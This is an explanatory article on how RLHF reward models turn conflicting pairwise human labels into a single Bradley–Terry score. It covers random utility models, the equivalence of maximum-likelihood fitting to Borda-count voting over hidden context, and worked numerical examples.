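# How a single reward score averages over differing values

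## Pairwise choices, random utility and the fitted reward score

A reward model is a program that gives a language model's response a single number, which is higher for responses people prefer. Developers fit the reward model to human judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments often conflict because people have different standards for a good answer, and sometimes one person cannot rank two answers at all. The fitted model still gives each response one number, so the fitting has to turn conflicting judgments into positions on a single scale. How it does this depends on a model of choice that dates from the 1920s.

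### Labels and choice shares

The reward score is fitted to pairwise labels. For each label, a person (the labeller) reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller chose the second response. The label doesn't record how strongly the labeller preferred that response, or whether the correct name or the word of caution decided the choice.

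Several labels on the same pair give more information than one because they can differ. The choice share p(a,b) is the fraction of labels on options a and b that favour a. If 62 of 100 labels favour a, then p(a,b) = 0.62 and p(b,a) = 0.38. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the underlying quantity as the probability that a labeller drawn at random from a population prefers a to b. The observed share estimates this probability, with a standard error of about five percentage points for 100 labels.

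### Random utility

In a random utility model, choices split because each one maximises a utility that varies randomly from one choice to the next. The utility of option a is u(a) + e(a), where u(a) is fixed and e(a) is a random deviation. The chooser picks a when u(a) + e(a) exceeds u(b) + e(b), or equivalently when e(b) − e(a) is less than u(a) − u(b). The share of choices that go to a is the probability that this happens, which depends only on the gap between the two fixed parts and the distribution of the deviations.

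The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first version in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times does not always prefer the same one. How good each specimen seems varies between occasions, and Thurstone chose the scale's spacing so that this variation follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the simplest case, the variations are independent and equally large for all specimens. The distance between two specimens is then the square root of two times the point on the standard normal curve below which the area equals the choice share. For a share of 0.62 that point is 0.305, so the distance is about 0.43 times the standard deviation for one specimen.

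The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF normally uses, has a logistic curve where Thurstone has a normal one:

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

The Bradley–Terry model is also a random utility model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the deviations that produce it as independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Inverting the formula gives the score gap u(a) − u(b) as ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With 62 labels for a and 38 for b, the odds are 1.63 to 1 and the score gap is about 0.49.

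| Choice share for a | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 62% | 1.63 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 3.29 |

Except at the extreme shares, the last two columns differ by a roughly constant factor, so the choice of model rarely matters much. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two models usually give very similar fits. They also trace the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

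Only the differences between scores affect the predicted shares, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. The formula also restricts which shares can occur together. If a beats b with 62 per cent and b beats c with 62 per cent, the two score differences add up to 0.98, and a must beat c with about 73 per cent. Real labels may instead split evenly between a and c, or even favour c, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no set of scores reproduces all three shares. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction by counting free parameters. Ten options have 45 pairwise shares, but the model has only nine free score differences to match them.

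### Fitting the scores

Maximum-likelihood fitting means choosing the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. For the single pair above, a candidate gap d has the log-likelihood 62 ln s + 38 ln(1 − s), where s is the share that the formula predicts from d. This is −69.3 at d = 0 and −88.7 at d = 2. It peaks at −66.4 when d = 0.49, where the predicted share equals the observed one. If all 100 labels had favoured a, there would be no peak, because increasing the gap would always raise the log-likelihood. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles such cases by adding a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique answer.

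With many options, the calculation covers all pairs at once, and when the scores cannot match every choice share, the fit is a compromise. Under certain sampling conditions, this compromise ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average choice share against the others. Each label enters the sum in the same way, whoever gave it. A "single-score fit" here means fitting one Bradley–Terry score per option to labels pooled from all labellers. Mixture models allow several groups, each with its own set of scores, but the standard reward model has one set.

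### From scores to a trained language model

A language model can produce too many different responses for anyone to keep a table with a score for each. Liu and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a unit that outputs one number. The rest of the network turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numerical features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the new unit computes a weighted sum of these features. If the features stay fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses. In practice, developers adjust the whole network along with the weights. The resulting model can score responses that no labeller has compared, which is necessary because a typical pair gets only a handful of labels.

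The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. They also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, because it could exploit flaws in the reward model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution to this trade-off: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. A gap of 0.49, which corresponds to a 62–38 split, multiplies the relative odds of the higher-scoring response by 1.63 when β is 1 and by about 134 when β is 10. In the second case, two responses that started out equally likely would end up at more than 99 to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, but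 it still fits the same Bradley–Terry model, using what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as an implicit reward difference.

### Why the labels on one pair split

The fit needs only the number of labels on each side. The reasons behind them can be quite different.

Some of the 38 dissenting labels may be mistakes that the labeller would take back on a second look. People sometimes misread or overlook an error. Fatigue, mood and framing can also alter one person's labels, according to the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among labellers, distinguishes this random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn.

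Other labels come from people who want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people rated each response for helpfulness. The labellers diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Response length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses played a part in 14 and 24 per cent. For example, sensible people could easily differ over two responses, one of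 356 words and one of 53, to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the splits reflect individual taste, not mistakes. They seem right that slips don't explain most of them. But the researchers inferred the causes from their own reading of the pairs, and since each of the four people judged a pair only once, a split may also partly reflect each person's own wavering.

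Labellers can also apply different criteria. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Two people with the same values can then give opposite labels because they are answering different questions. Sometimes developers introduce the difference themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which labellers compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the two parts are pooled, the reward model's inputs don't show which criterion a labeller used. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. By that definition, the labeller's identity is also hidden context.

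The remaining possibility is a person who cannot rank the two options, a case that the standard theory of choice rules out by assumption. *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) sets out this assumption, the axiom of completeness, under which a person comparing any two options holds that the first is at least as good as the second, that the second is at least as good as the first, or both. A person who holds both is indifferent and considers the options equally good, as someone normally would when offered two cups of tea from the same pot. A person who holds neither finds the options incomparable. Someone choosing between a post abroad and a life near an ailing parent may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one settles the choice, as a biscuit served with one of the cups would,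 but a slightly higher salary may not make the choice about the post abroad any easier.

Both people give an answer when a form has only two buttons. Thurstone's method also allowed no "equal" judgments. MultiPref does let labellers report a tie, but a torn labeller might also choose that option, so a tie is weak evidence of indifference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a further state, the non-attitude, in which a person has no view and answers because the task requires it. Being torn is different because it involves at least two considerations that favour different options. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) mentions several conflicting utilities within one person as a departure from rational choice, distinct from the difficulty of telling apart two options of nearly equal utility.

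### One person's wavering or a population's shares

Batley gives a small example of random utility in which one person chooses on five occasions. Apart from an option the person never picks, there are two options. One has a utility of 3 every time, while the other has a utility of 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two. The person therefore chooses the first option three times out of five, a choice share of 0.6. The same utilities could instead belong to five people who each choose once and whose preferences never change, and the share would still be 0.6.

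The economist Daniel McFadden, in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), stated the general point that a single subject who draws a fresh utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing utility functions, from which an experimenter draws one person at a time. Random utility theory began around 1960, in Jacob Marschak's work, as an account of one person's repeated choices. According to Batley, McFadden recast it as a model of populations, which suited economists because their data and interests concerned markets.

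Decades earlier, Thurstone had also extended a model of one observer to a group, though with more hesitation. The normal distribution was part of how he defined the scale for one observer, but it became an assumption for a group in which each member judges once. He thought the assumption safe only if the members did not split into camps biased for or against certain features of the items being compared.

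The 62 labels out of 100 for a might come from one person asked a hundred times, from 62 people who firmly prefer a and 38 who just as firmly prefer b, or from a hundred people who each lean slightly towards a. The formula gives the same fitted gap of 0.49 in all these cases. Telling them apart requires data on who gave which label, and preferably more than one answer from each person to the same question. *A Measure of Behavioral Heterogeneity* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2026) shows that variation in choices can be divided into a part within persons and a part between them, but it starts from each individual's choice probabilities, which a pooled share does not contain. A labeller who finds the two options incomparable fits neither McFadden's wavering subject nor his population of fixed tastes, since both have a complete ranking at the moment of choice. Under a forced choice, that labeller's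 answer is still counted as a label for a or for b.

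## The case for treating variation as noise around one utility

A developer may have grounds to treat all disagreement between labels as noise around one utility, even knowing that it has many causes. Companies usually deploy one language model to everybody, and training it requires one ranking of responses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) criticise the single-utility assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* but accept this requirement. Developers often cannot tell what kind of user is asking, and on questions of truth or safety they may want to give everyone the same answer anyway.

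The statistical argument is that errors cancel. Suppose each label favours the better response with probability 0.62, and the errors are independent. The majority of 11 labels is then right about 80 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 more than 99 per cent. A real pair often gets only one label, but the reward model pools evidence across pairs through the features that responses share. If one labeller mistakenly rewards a rambling answer, labels on other rambling answers can make up for it.

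Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the scores need not predict the choice shares accurately, because picking the best response only requires the right order. (Training with a penalty for drift also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.) They assume only that labellers pick the better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference in utility is larger. From this they prove that a model that matches more than 85 per cent of the labels will also put most pairs in the right order. In the paper's numerical example, however, labellers are right between 67 and 84 per cent of the time, and no model can match their labels more often than that, so none could reach the 85 per cent threshold. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it looks, although the idea that errors cancel doesn't depend on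 it.

### When the noise is the same for every option

A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives the standard assumption better support. They split each option's utility into a fixed part and a deviation, as random utility models do, and take the fixed part to be the option's average utility over all hidden contexts. The theorem requires the deviations to be independent and identically distributed across options. This means that how much a labeller overrates one option gives no information about how much they overrate another, and that the deviations have the same spread and shape for every option. A mild technical condition also requires the difference between two deviations to be below zero exactly half the time and to have some chance of falling within any interval just above zero, however narrow. Uniform and normal deviations both meet this condition. With unlimited labels and all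 pairs equally likely to be compared, the fit then scores option a above option b exactly when a has the higher average utility.

Suppose that a has a higher average utility than b. When labellers compare the two directly, they choose a more than half the time, because the deviations favour each option equally often and a has the higher average. For any third option c, they choose a over c at least as often as they choose b over c, because the deviations have the same distribution in both comparisons and a again has the higher average. The average choice share of a is therefore higher than that of b. Since the fit ranks options by this average (their Borda count), it ranks a above b.

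The proof doesn't require the deviations to follow the Gumbel distribution that produces the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a, b and c have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and every deviation is uniform between −2 and 2. Then a beats b in 61.7 per cent of comparisons, b beats c in 61.7 per cent and a beats c in 71.9 per cent. These shares don't quite follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which the first two would imply that a beats c in 72.2 per cent, but the fitted model still orders the options correctly. The theorem concerns only this order, not whether options should be ranked by average utility.

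### Which labels meet the condition

The simplest case that meets this condition is Thurstone's judge of handwriting, whose variation is independent and equal. Slips and passing moods can also meet it if they affect all responses alike.

Differences between people can also be treated as noise. According to Sun and colleagues, the usual account of RLHF assumes that each labeller adds a personal bias to the true utility of each response, then picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that all these biases are independent draws from one distribution, so in effect each labeller's taste is drawn afresh for every response.

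In practice, a labeller's deviations are correlated across responses. Someone who likes detail will tend to overrate long responses in general. Overrating every response equally would do no harm, because the effect cancels in each comparison, but a taste for length raises long responses relative to short ones. Besides disagreements over length, Zhang and colleagues found that formatting played a part in 20 per cent of the divided pairs they read from MultiPref and 32 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. Preferences about headings and lists also carry over from one response to the next.

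The spread of the deviations can also differ between options. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information helps a few users a great deal and mildly annoys the rest, whereas users may differ much less about a deadline reminder. Pooling labels for helpfulness and harmlessness has a similar effect. Instructions for a crime may rate well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, while a soup recipe rates about equally well on both.

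A simulation in the same paper isolates this problem. The options are numbers between 0 and 1, and each option's average utility equals its number. Below 0.8, the utility never varies. From 0.8 upwards, it is either zero or twice the number, with equal probability. The fitted scores closely followed the average choice shares and departed from average utility. Under this setup, the options at 0.9 and 0.4 each win half of their comparisons on average, so the fit ranks them level.

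The condition can fail even if everyone has the same utility. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers labellers who share one utility but notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's example, a is best, b is next and c is worst. With one choice of numbers, labellers prefer a to b and a to c in 60 per cent of comparisons, but prefer b to c in 88 per cent, perhaps because c's flaw is obvious beside b and hard to spot beside a. The majority is right about every pair, but b has an average choice share of 64 per cent against 60 per cent for a, and the fit ranks b first. So the variation has to be noise around one utility, and that noise also has to be similar from pair to pair.

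### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The fit still has a definite target when the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that it is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice shares, where Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance. For a pair with true share p and predicted share q, this divergence is

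D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.62 and q is 0.5, it is 0.029. Over 100 labels split 62–38, that adds up to 2.9, which is the log-likelihood lost by setting the score gap to zero instead of its best value. Maximising the likelihood and minimising the divergence are the same calculation, apart from a constant that does not depend on the scores.

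With many pairs, the fit minimises the average divergence, weighted by how often labellers compare each pair. A pair compared ten times as often counts ten times as much. The result therefore depends partly on a data collection decision unrelated to anyone's values, and collecting more labels in the same proportions won't change that.

If some set of scores matches all the shares exactly, the fit recovers the shares. Pukdee and colleagues show that this requires a positive number h for each option such that, for every pair that labellers compare, the odds of a over b equal h(a)/h(b). The score of a is then ln h(a). Since score gaps add up, Xing tests the condition by checking that the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. Passing the test is also sufficient, as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

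Developers can also produce data that meets the condition by design. For each prompt, they draw the winning response from one distribution and the losing response independently from another. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Writing the winning response by editing the losing one breaks this independence, and Pukdee and colleagues regard such data as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

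### Why a mixture usually fails the test

Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of labels, and each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model exactly. Group 1 has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and Group 2 has utilities of 0, 0 and 2. The last column gives the closest single Bradley–Terry model when all three pairs are compared equally often.

| Comparison | Group 1 share | Group 2 share | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds | Fitted share |
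|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 73.1% | 50.0% | 61.6% | 0.47 | 60.2% |
| b over c | 73.1% | 11.9% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 41.1% |
| a over c | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 0 | 51.4% |

The log-odds of preferring a to b and b to c sum to 0.17, but the log-odds of preferring a to c are 0. No single set of scores can produce all three log-odds, so a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

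This happens because pooling averages the shares, while the Bradley–Terry model adds log-odds, and the logistic curve that connects the two is not a straight line. For b against c, the groups' utility gaps of 1 and −2 average −0.5, which corresponds to a share of 37.8 per cent, but the pooled share is 42.5 per cent. The curve flattens at the extremes, so group 2's gap, though twice as large, moves the share less than twice as far from 50 per cent. Shirali and colleagues point out that pooling would yield average utilities if the average share always equalled the share at the average gap. That is nearly true when the groups' gaps are similar, but can be quite wrong when they differ.

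Shirali and colleagues prove the same result with two groups that rank three options identically. One group's utilities are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are 1, 2 and 4, so the groups differ only in how strongly they prefer the last option. The test still fails, though narrowly. The log-odds for the two steps from the best option to the worst sum to 2.42, while the direct comparison gives 2.40.

A defender of the single-score fit could argue that the errors in such cases are small. In the table, each fitted share is off by only 1.4 percentage points, well within the sampling error of 100 labels. That is a fair point about prediction, but the size of the misfit is a poor guide to how much people disagree. If one group has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and an equally large group has 0, 1 and 2, every pooled share is 50 per cent and a single-score model fits perfectly. It gives all three options the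 same score, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

More data also won't remove a misfit where there is one. Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on synthetic comparisons among 16 items. One set of choice shares followed a Bradley–Terry model. They altered a second set so that it no longer followed such a model, but the Bradley–Terry model closest to it was still the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered one. The learned scores were approaching the same target in both cases. Misfit of this kind also occurs in real data. Xing found loops in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, that were larger than sampling noise could explain.

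### The discarded remainder

With one score per option, the fit uses very little of the data. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the scores depend only on how many comparisons each option wins. Fang and colleagues mention a related argument for the model. Among all models with the same average win rates, it has the greatest total entropy, so it adds the least further structure to the choice shares. This is a good reason to use the model for someone who believes the rest of the pattern is noise.

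The same property means that the scores don't reflect the rest of the pattern. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, reversing all three labels still leaves each option with one win, so the scores stay the same. In the table above, the 0.17 that the scores cannot reproduce comes from two groups with different utilities. In Xing's example, a similar remainder comes from a flaw that people overlook. It could also come from one person who weighs different considerations in different comparisons. The fit discards the remainder in all these cases, as it would if people had labeled carelessly.

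## The case that the fit counts votes over hidden context

Fitting a reward model is much like counting votes, since the scores depend only on how many comparisons each option wins. In December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues made this connection formal. They describe all variation in the labels as hidden context and prove that a single-score fit then ranks options by the Borda count. In this rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked lower. On this view, a developer who pools labels is holding an election, and the reward score is a tally of votes rather than an estimate of one true utility.

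### A utility for each context

In this framework, the utility of an option a also depends on the hidden context z, so it becomes u(a,z). The context varies from label to label according to some distribution. Once the context is fixed, so is the label. The labeller picks the option with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a label for each side. The choice share is the average of these outcomes over all contexts:

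p(a,b) = P(u(a,z) > u(b,z)) + ½ P(u(a,z) = u(b,z))

In the college applicant chatbot example, z could record whether a customer's family has a high income. If 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, while the other 20 per cent want to, then a response that leaves the grant out has a choice share of 0.8. The share is the same whether the information matters only a little to the low-income customers or determines whether they can afford college.

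The framework is general because z can stand for almost anything. It can be the labeller's identity when people disagree, or the criterion a labeller applies when criteria differ. To represent one person's wavering, z can be a list of random deviations, one per option, with u(a,z) equal to a fixed utility plus the deviation for a. If the deviations are independent and normal with equal variance, this is Thurstone's model. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include facts that the labeller knows and the reward model doesn't, such as the day of the week. But u(a,z) is always a number, so a labeller has a complete ranking in every context. The framework can therefore represent a person who finds two options incomparable only as someone whose utilities tie or vary.

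### From the likelihood to the Borda count

The proof follows from asking how the likelihood changes when one option's score goes up a little. Take a single pair, a and c, with choice share p and predicted share s. The pair's average log-likelihood is p ln s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). When the score gap grows, s rises at the rate s(1 − s), so the log-likelihood changes at the rate

p(1 − s) − (1 − p)s = p − s

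The pair therefore pushes *a*'s score up if labellers choose *a* more often than the model predicts, and down if they choose it less often.

Option a meets every other option, and all these pairs push on the same score. The penalty on large scores pulls it back towards zero. At the best fit, the forces on each score cancel. Writing r(a) for the fitted score, σ for the logistic function and λ for the strength of the penalty (which absorbs a constant factor), this gives

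Σ p(a,c) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) + λr(a)

where both sums run over every option c other than a. The left side is the option's summed choice shares, and the right side contains only scores.

The right side is not yet the same function for every option, because the sum for a leaves out a and the sum for b leaves out b. The remedy is to let each option also meet a copy of itself. Its share in that contest is ½, and so is σ(0), so the equation still holds with ½ added to both sides. The right side is now G(r(a)), where

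G(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) + λt

and the sum runs over all options. Every term in G either increases with t or, if there is no penalty, vanishes, and the logistic terms always increase. An option with larger summed shares must therefore have a higher score, and an option with a higher score must have larger summed shares. Dividing the sums by the number of options gives the Borda count. (Counting the contest with the copy rescales it but leaves the order alone.)

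The two groups in the table of pooled and fitted shares above provide a check. Labellers chose a over b in 61.6 per cent of comparisons and a over c in 50.0 per cent, while the fit predicted 60.2 and 51.4. Both pairs add up to 111.6. The observed and predicted sums also match for b, at 80.9, and for c, at 107.5, although every individual prediction is slightly off. The fit ranks a first, c second and b last, even though a and c have the same average utility over the two groups.

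The equation between observed and predicted sums is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo's 1929 paper and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that the shares follow the model. Rajkumar and Agarwal dropped that assumption in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014). They showed that a version of the Borda count and maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley–Terry model both converge to an optimal ranking under a condition strictly more general than the model, which surprised them in the case of maximum-likelihood fitting. Siththaranjan and colleagues interpreted p(a,b) as an average over contexts, which turned a fact about ranking algorithms into one about whose preferences a reward model follows.

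### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes unlimited labels, so that observed shares equal true ones. It also weights every pair equally, which requires developers to sample pairs uniformly. Halpern and colleagues show that if developers instead draw both responses independently from some other distribution, the theorem still holds for a Borda count weighted by that distribution, so the ranking can change with the sampling. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for DPO.

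The proof's least realistic assumption is that one option's score can change while all the others stay fixed. A neural network can't do this, because changing one weight alters the scores of many responses. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit satisfies one equation per feature, not one per option, and a network usually has far fewer features than there are possible responses.

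This can undo even the theorem's weakest guarantee. Suppose that every labeller prefers a to b. Then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to it, so a does at least as well as b against every rival and also wins their direct contest. Its Borda count is therefore higher, and a fit with free scores ranks it higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this argument for a crowd whose members have different goals but agree on certain pairs. Pooling their labels preserves the order of those pairs. However, Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that a score linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. The same weights have to fit all comparisons at once, so many comparisons along one direction in the feature space can outweigh a unanimous one along another. The theorem shows that such populations exist but not how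 common they are, and a large network seems unlikely to reverse a preference that everyone shares very often. Still, the Borda count describes an idealised reward model, and a real one can depart from it.

Developers can also change the voting rule without noticing. When several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Each option's share of the labels against a rival then becomes 0 or 1, and the sum of its shares is the number of rivals it defeats by majority. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, Copeland's. In Xing's example of the overlooked flaw, a fit to the individual labels ranks b first, although most labellers prefer a to each of its rivals. With the same preferences, a fit to the majority labels ranks a first.

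Many voting rules award points by position on each voter's list, such as one point for first place and none for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only rule of this kind, up to rescaling, that can be calculated from choice shares alone, which is why pairwise labels produce it rather than another such rule. Suppose one voter ranks b, a, c from best to worst and another ranks c, a, b. All three choice shares are 50 per cent, as they would be if the voters instead ranked a, b, c and c, b, a. But b has one first place in the first electorate and none in the second. A developer who knows only the shares can't tell the two electorates apart, and so can't apply a rule that rewards first places. The developer can still apply Copeland's rule, which depends only on the pairwise majorities.

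### Percentiles in place of utilities

The Borda count can also be calculated one context at a time, which shows more clearly how it differs from average utility. Let F_z(x) be the fraction of options whose utility in context z is below x, plus half the fraction whose utility is exactly x. This is the percentile rank of an option with utility x in that context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

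BC(a) = E[F_z(u(a,z))]

where E stands for the average over contexts. The proof only reverses the order of two averages. The Borda count of a is its average result over all rivals and all contexts. Averaging over contexts first gives the choice shares. Averaging over rivals first gives the fraction of options that a beats in one context, which is its percentile rank there.

For a labeller whose utilities for four options are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the percentile ranks are 87.5, 62.5, 37.5 and 12.5. If the first utility were 100 instead of 4, the ranks would be the same. They average 50 whatever the utilities are, so they add up to the same total in every context. In this sense each context counts as one vote, and a labeller who cares intensely about the outcome has no more influence than one who barely cares.

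Average utility has the same form as the identity, with u(a,z) in place of its percentile rank. Utility and percentile rank differ most at the extremes. If the utilities in a context follow a normal distribution, an option one standard deviation above the mean is at the 84th percentile, 34 points above an average option. The step from two standard deviations to three is just as large in utility, but it raises the percentile only from 97.7 to 99.9. This compression puts the Pell Grant information at a disadvantage, because its great value to a minority is counted as little more than a high rank.

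Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues think average utility would serve the low-income students better, but they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A defender of the Borda count could add that average utility requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which pairwise labels don't provide. Percentile ranks don't require one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the count favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrower majority backs strongly. The classic complaint is that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

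The defence works best when the contexts are people, since giving each person an equal vote is a familiar idea of fairness. It is much weaker when the contexts are criteria. If a dataset has twice as many labels for helpfulness as for harmlessness, helpfulness gets twice as many votes, and perhaps nobody chose that ratio. Equal votes are even harder to justify when the contexts are one person's passing moods, because a tired judgment late in the day counts as much as a careful one.

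An election also gives voters a reason to vote tactically. Under the Borda count, someone who wants candidate a to win can help by ranking its strongest rival last, whatever their real opinion of that rival. A labeller could do the same by choosing against the rival in every comparison, even when the other response is plainly worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive as a weakness of RLHF. One labeller would have little effect on a large dataset, but an organised group could have more.

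### Where the two orders come apart

In the simulation with options between 0 and 1, the percentile identity makes it possible to work out the Borda count by hand. The context z is a fair coin toss that determines whether an option a at 0.8 or above has a utility of 2a or zero. The toss doesn't affect options below 0.8.

After a favourable toss, an option a below 0.8 loses to every option at 0.8 or above, and its percentile rank, as a fraction, is a. After an unfavourable toss, those higher options drop to zero and it beats them, so its rank rises to a + 0.2. Its Borda count is the average of the two ranks, a + 0.1. An option a at 0.8 or above also has a rank of a after a favourable toss. After an unfavourable toss, it loses to every option below 0.8 and ties with the other options at 0.8 or above, which make up a fifth of the total, so its rank is 0.1. Its Borda count is therefore (a + 0.1)/2.

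| Option | Average utility | Rank, favourable toss | Rank, unfavourable toss | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Average utility hardly changes between 0.79 and 0.80, but the Borda count falls by half. A favourable toss raises the utility of the option at 0.80 to 1.6, but its rank doesn't reflect the gain, because a utility of 0.8 would already have beaten everything below it. An unfavourable toss moves it down nearly the whole scale. The option with the highest average utility, at 1.00, ends up level with the one at 0.45. If the favourable utilities were 200a instead of 2a, the average utilities from 0.8 upwards would be a hundred times larger, but every rank and Borda count in the table would stay the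 same.

### Pooled labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect of hidden context in a language-model experiment with the Anthropic dataset, in which some labels follow helpfulness and others harmlessness. They first trained a reward model on the original labels and found that the criterion wasn't very hidden. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the other part were ordinary requests, so the reward model could apply the criterion that matched the type of prompt. They therefore had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human labeller, the two agreed 63 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers and labellers had agreed when Anthropic built the dataset.

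They then fine-tuned three reward models from LLaMA 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, using the helpfulness labels for one, the harmlessness labels for another and both sets for the third. They tested these on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent and the model trained on both in 25.1 per cent, or 47 pairs. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness model matched human judgments of helpfulness 72.6 per cent of the time, the model trained on both 68.2 per cent and the harmlessness model 49.5 per cent. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so the harmlessness model had learned nothing useful about helpfulness.

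The experiment shows that pooling two criteria can produce a reward model that favours harmful answers much more often than one trained on harmlessness labels alone, but it is weaker evidence about voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pooled rate by the Borda count, under which a very helpful answer can make up for being harmful. But almost any way of averaging two criteria would give a rate between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two specialised models to follow would give about 28 per cent, which is within sampling error of the observed rate. Singling out the Borda count would require knowing the utilities, as in the simulation. The need to relabel half the data also suggests that pooling does less damage when prompts reveal the criterion.

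### Learning a distribution of utilities

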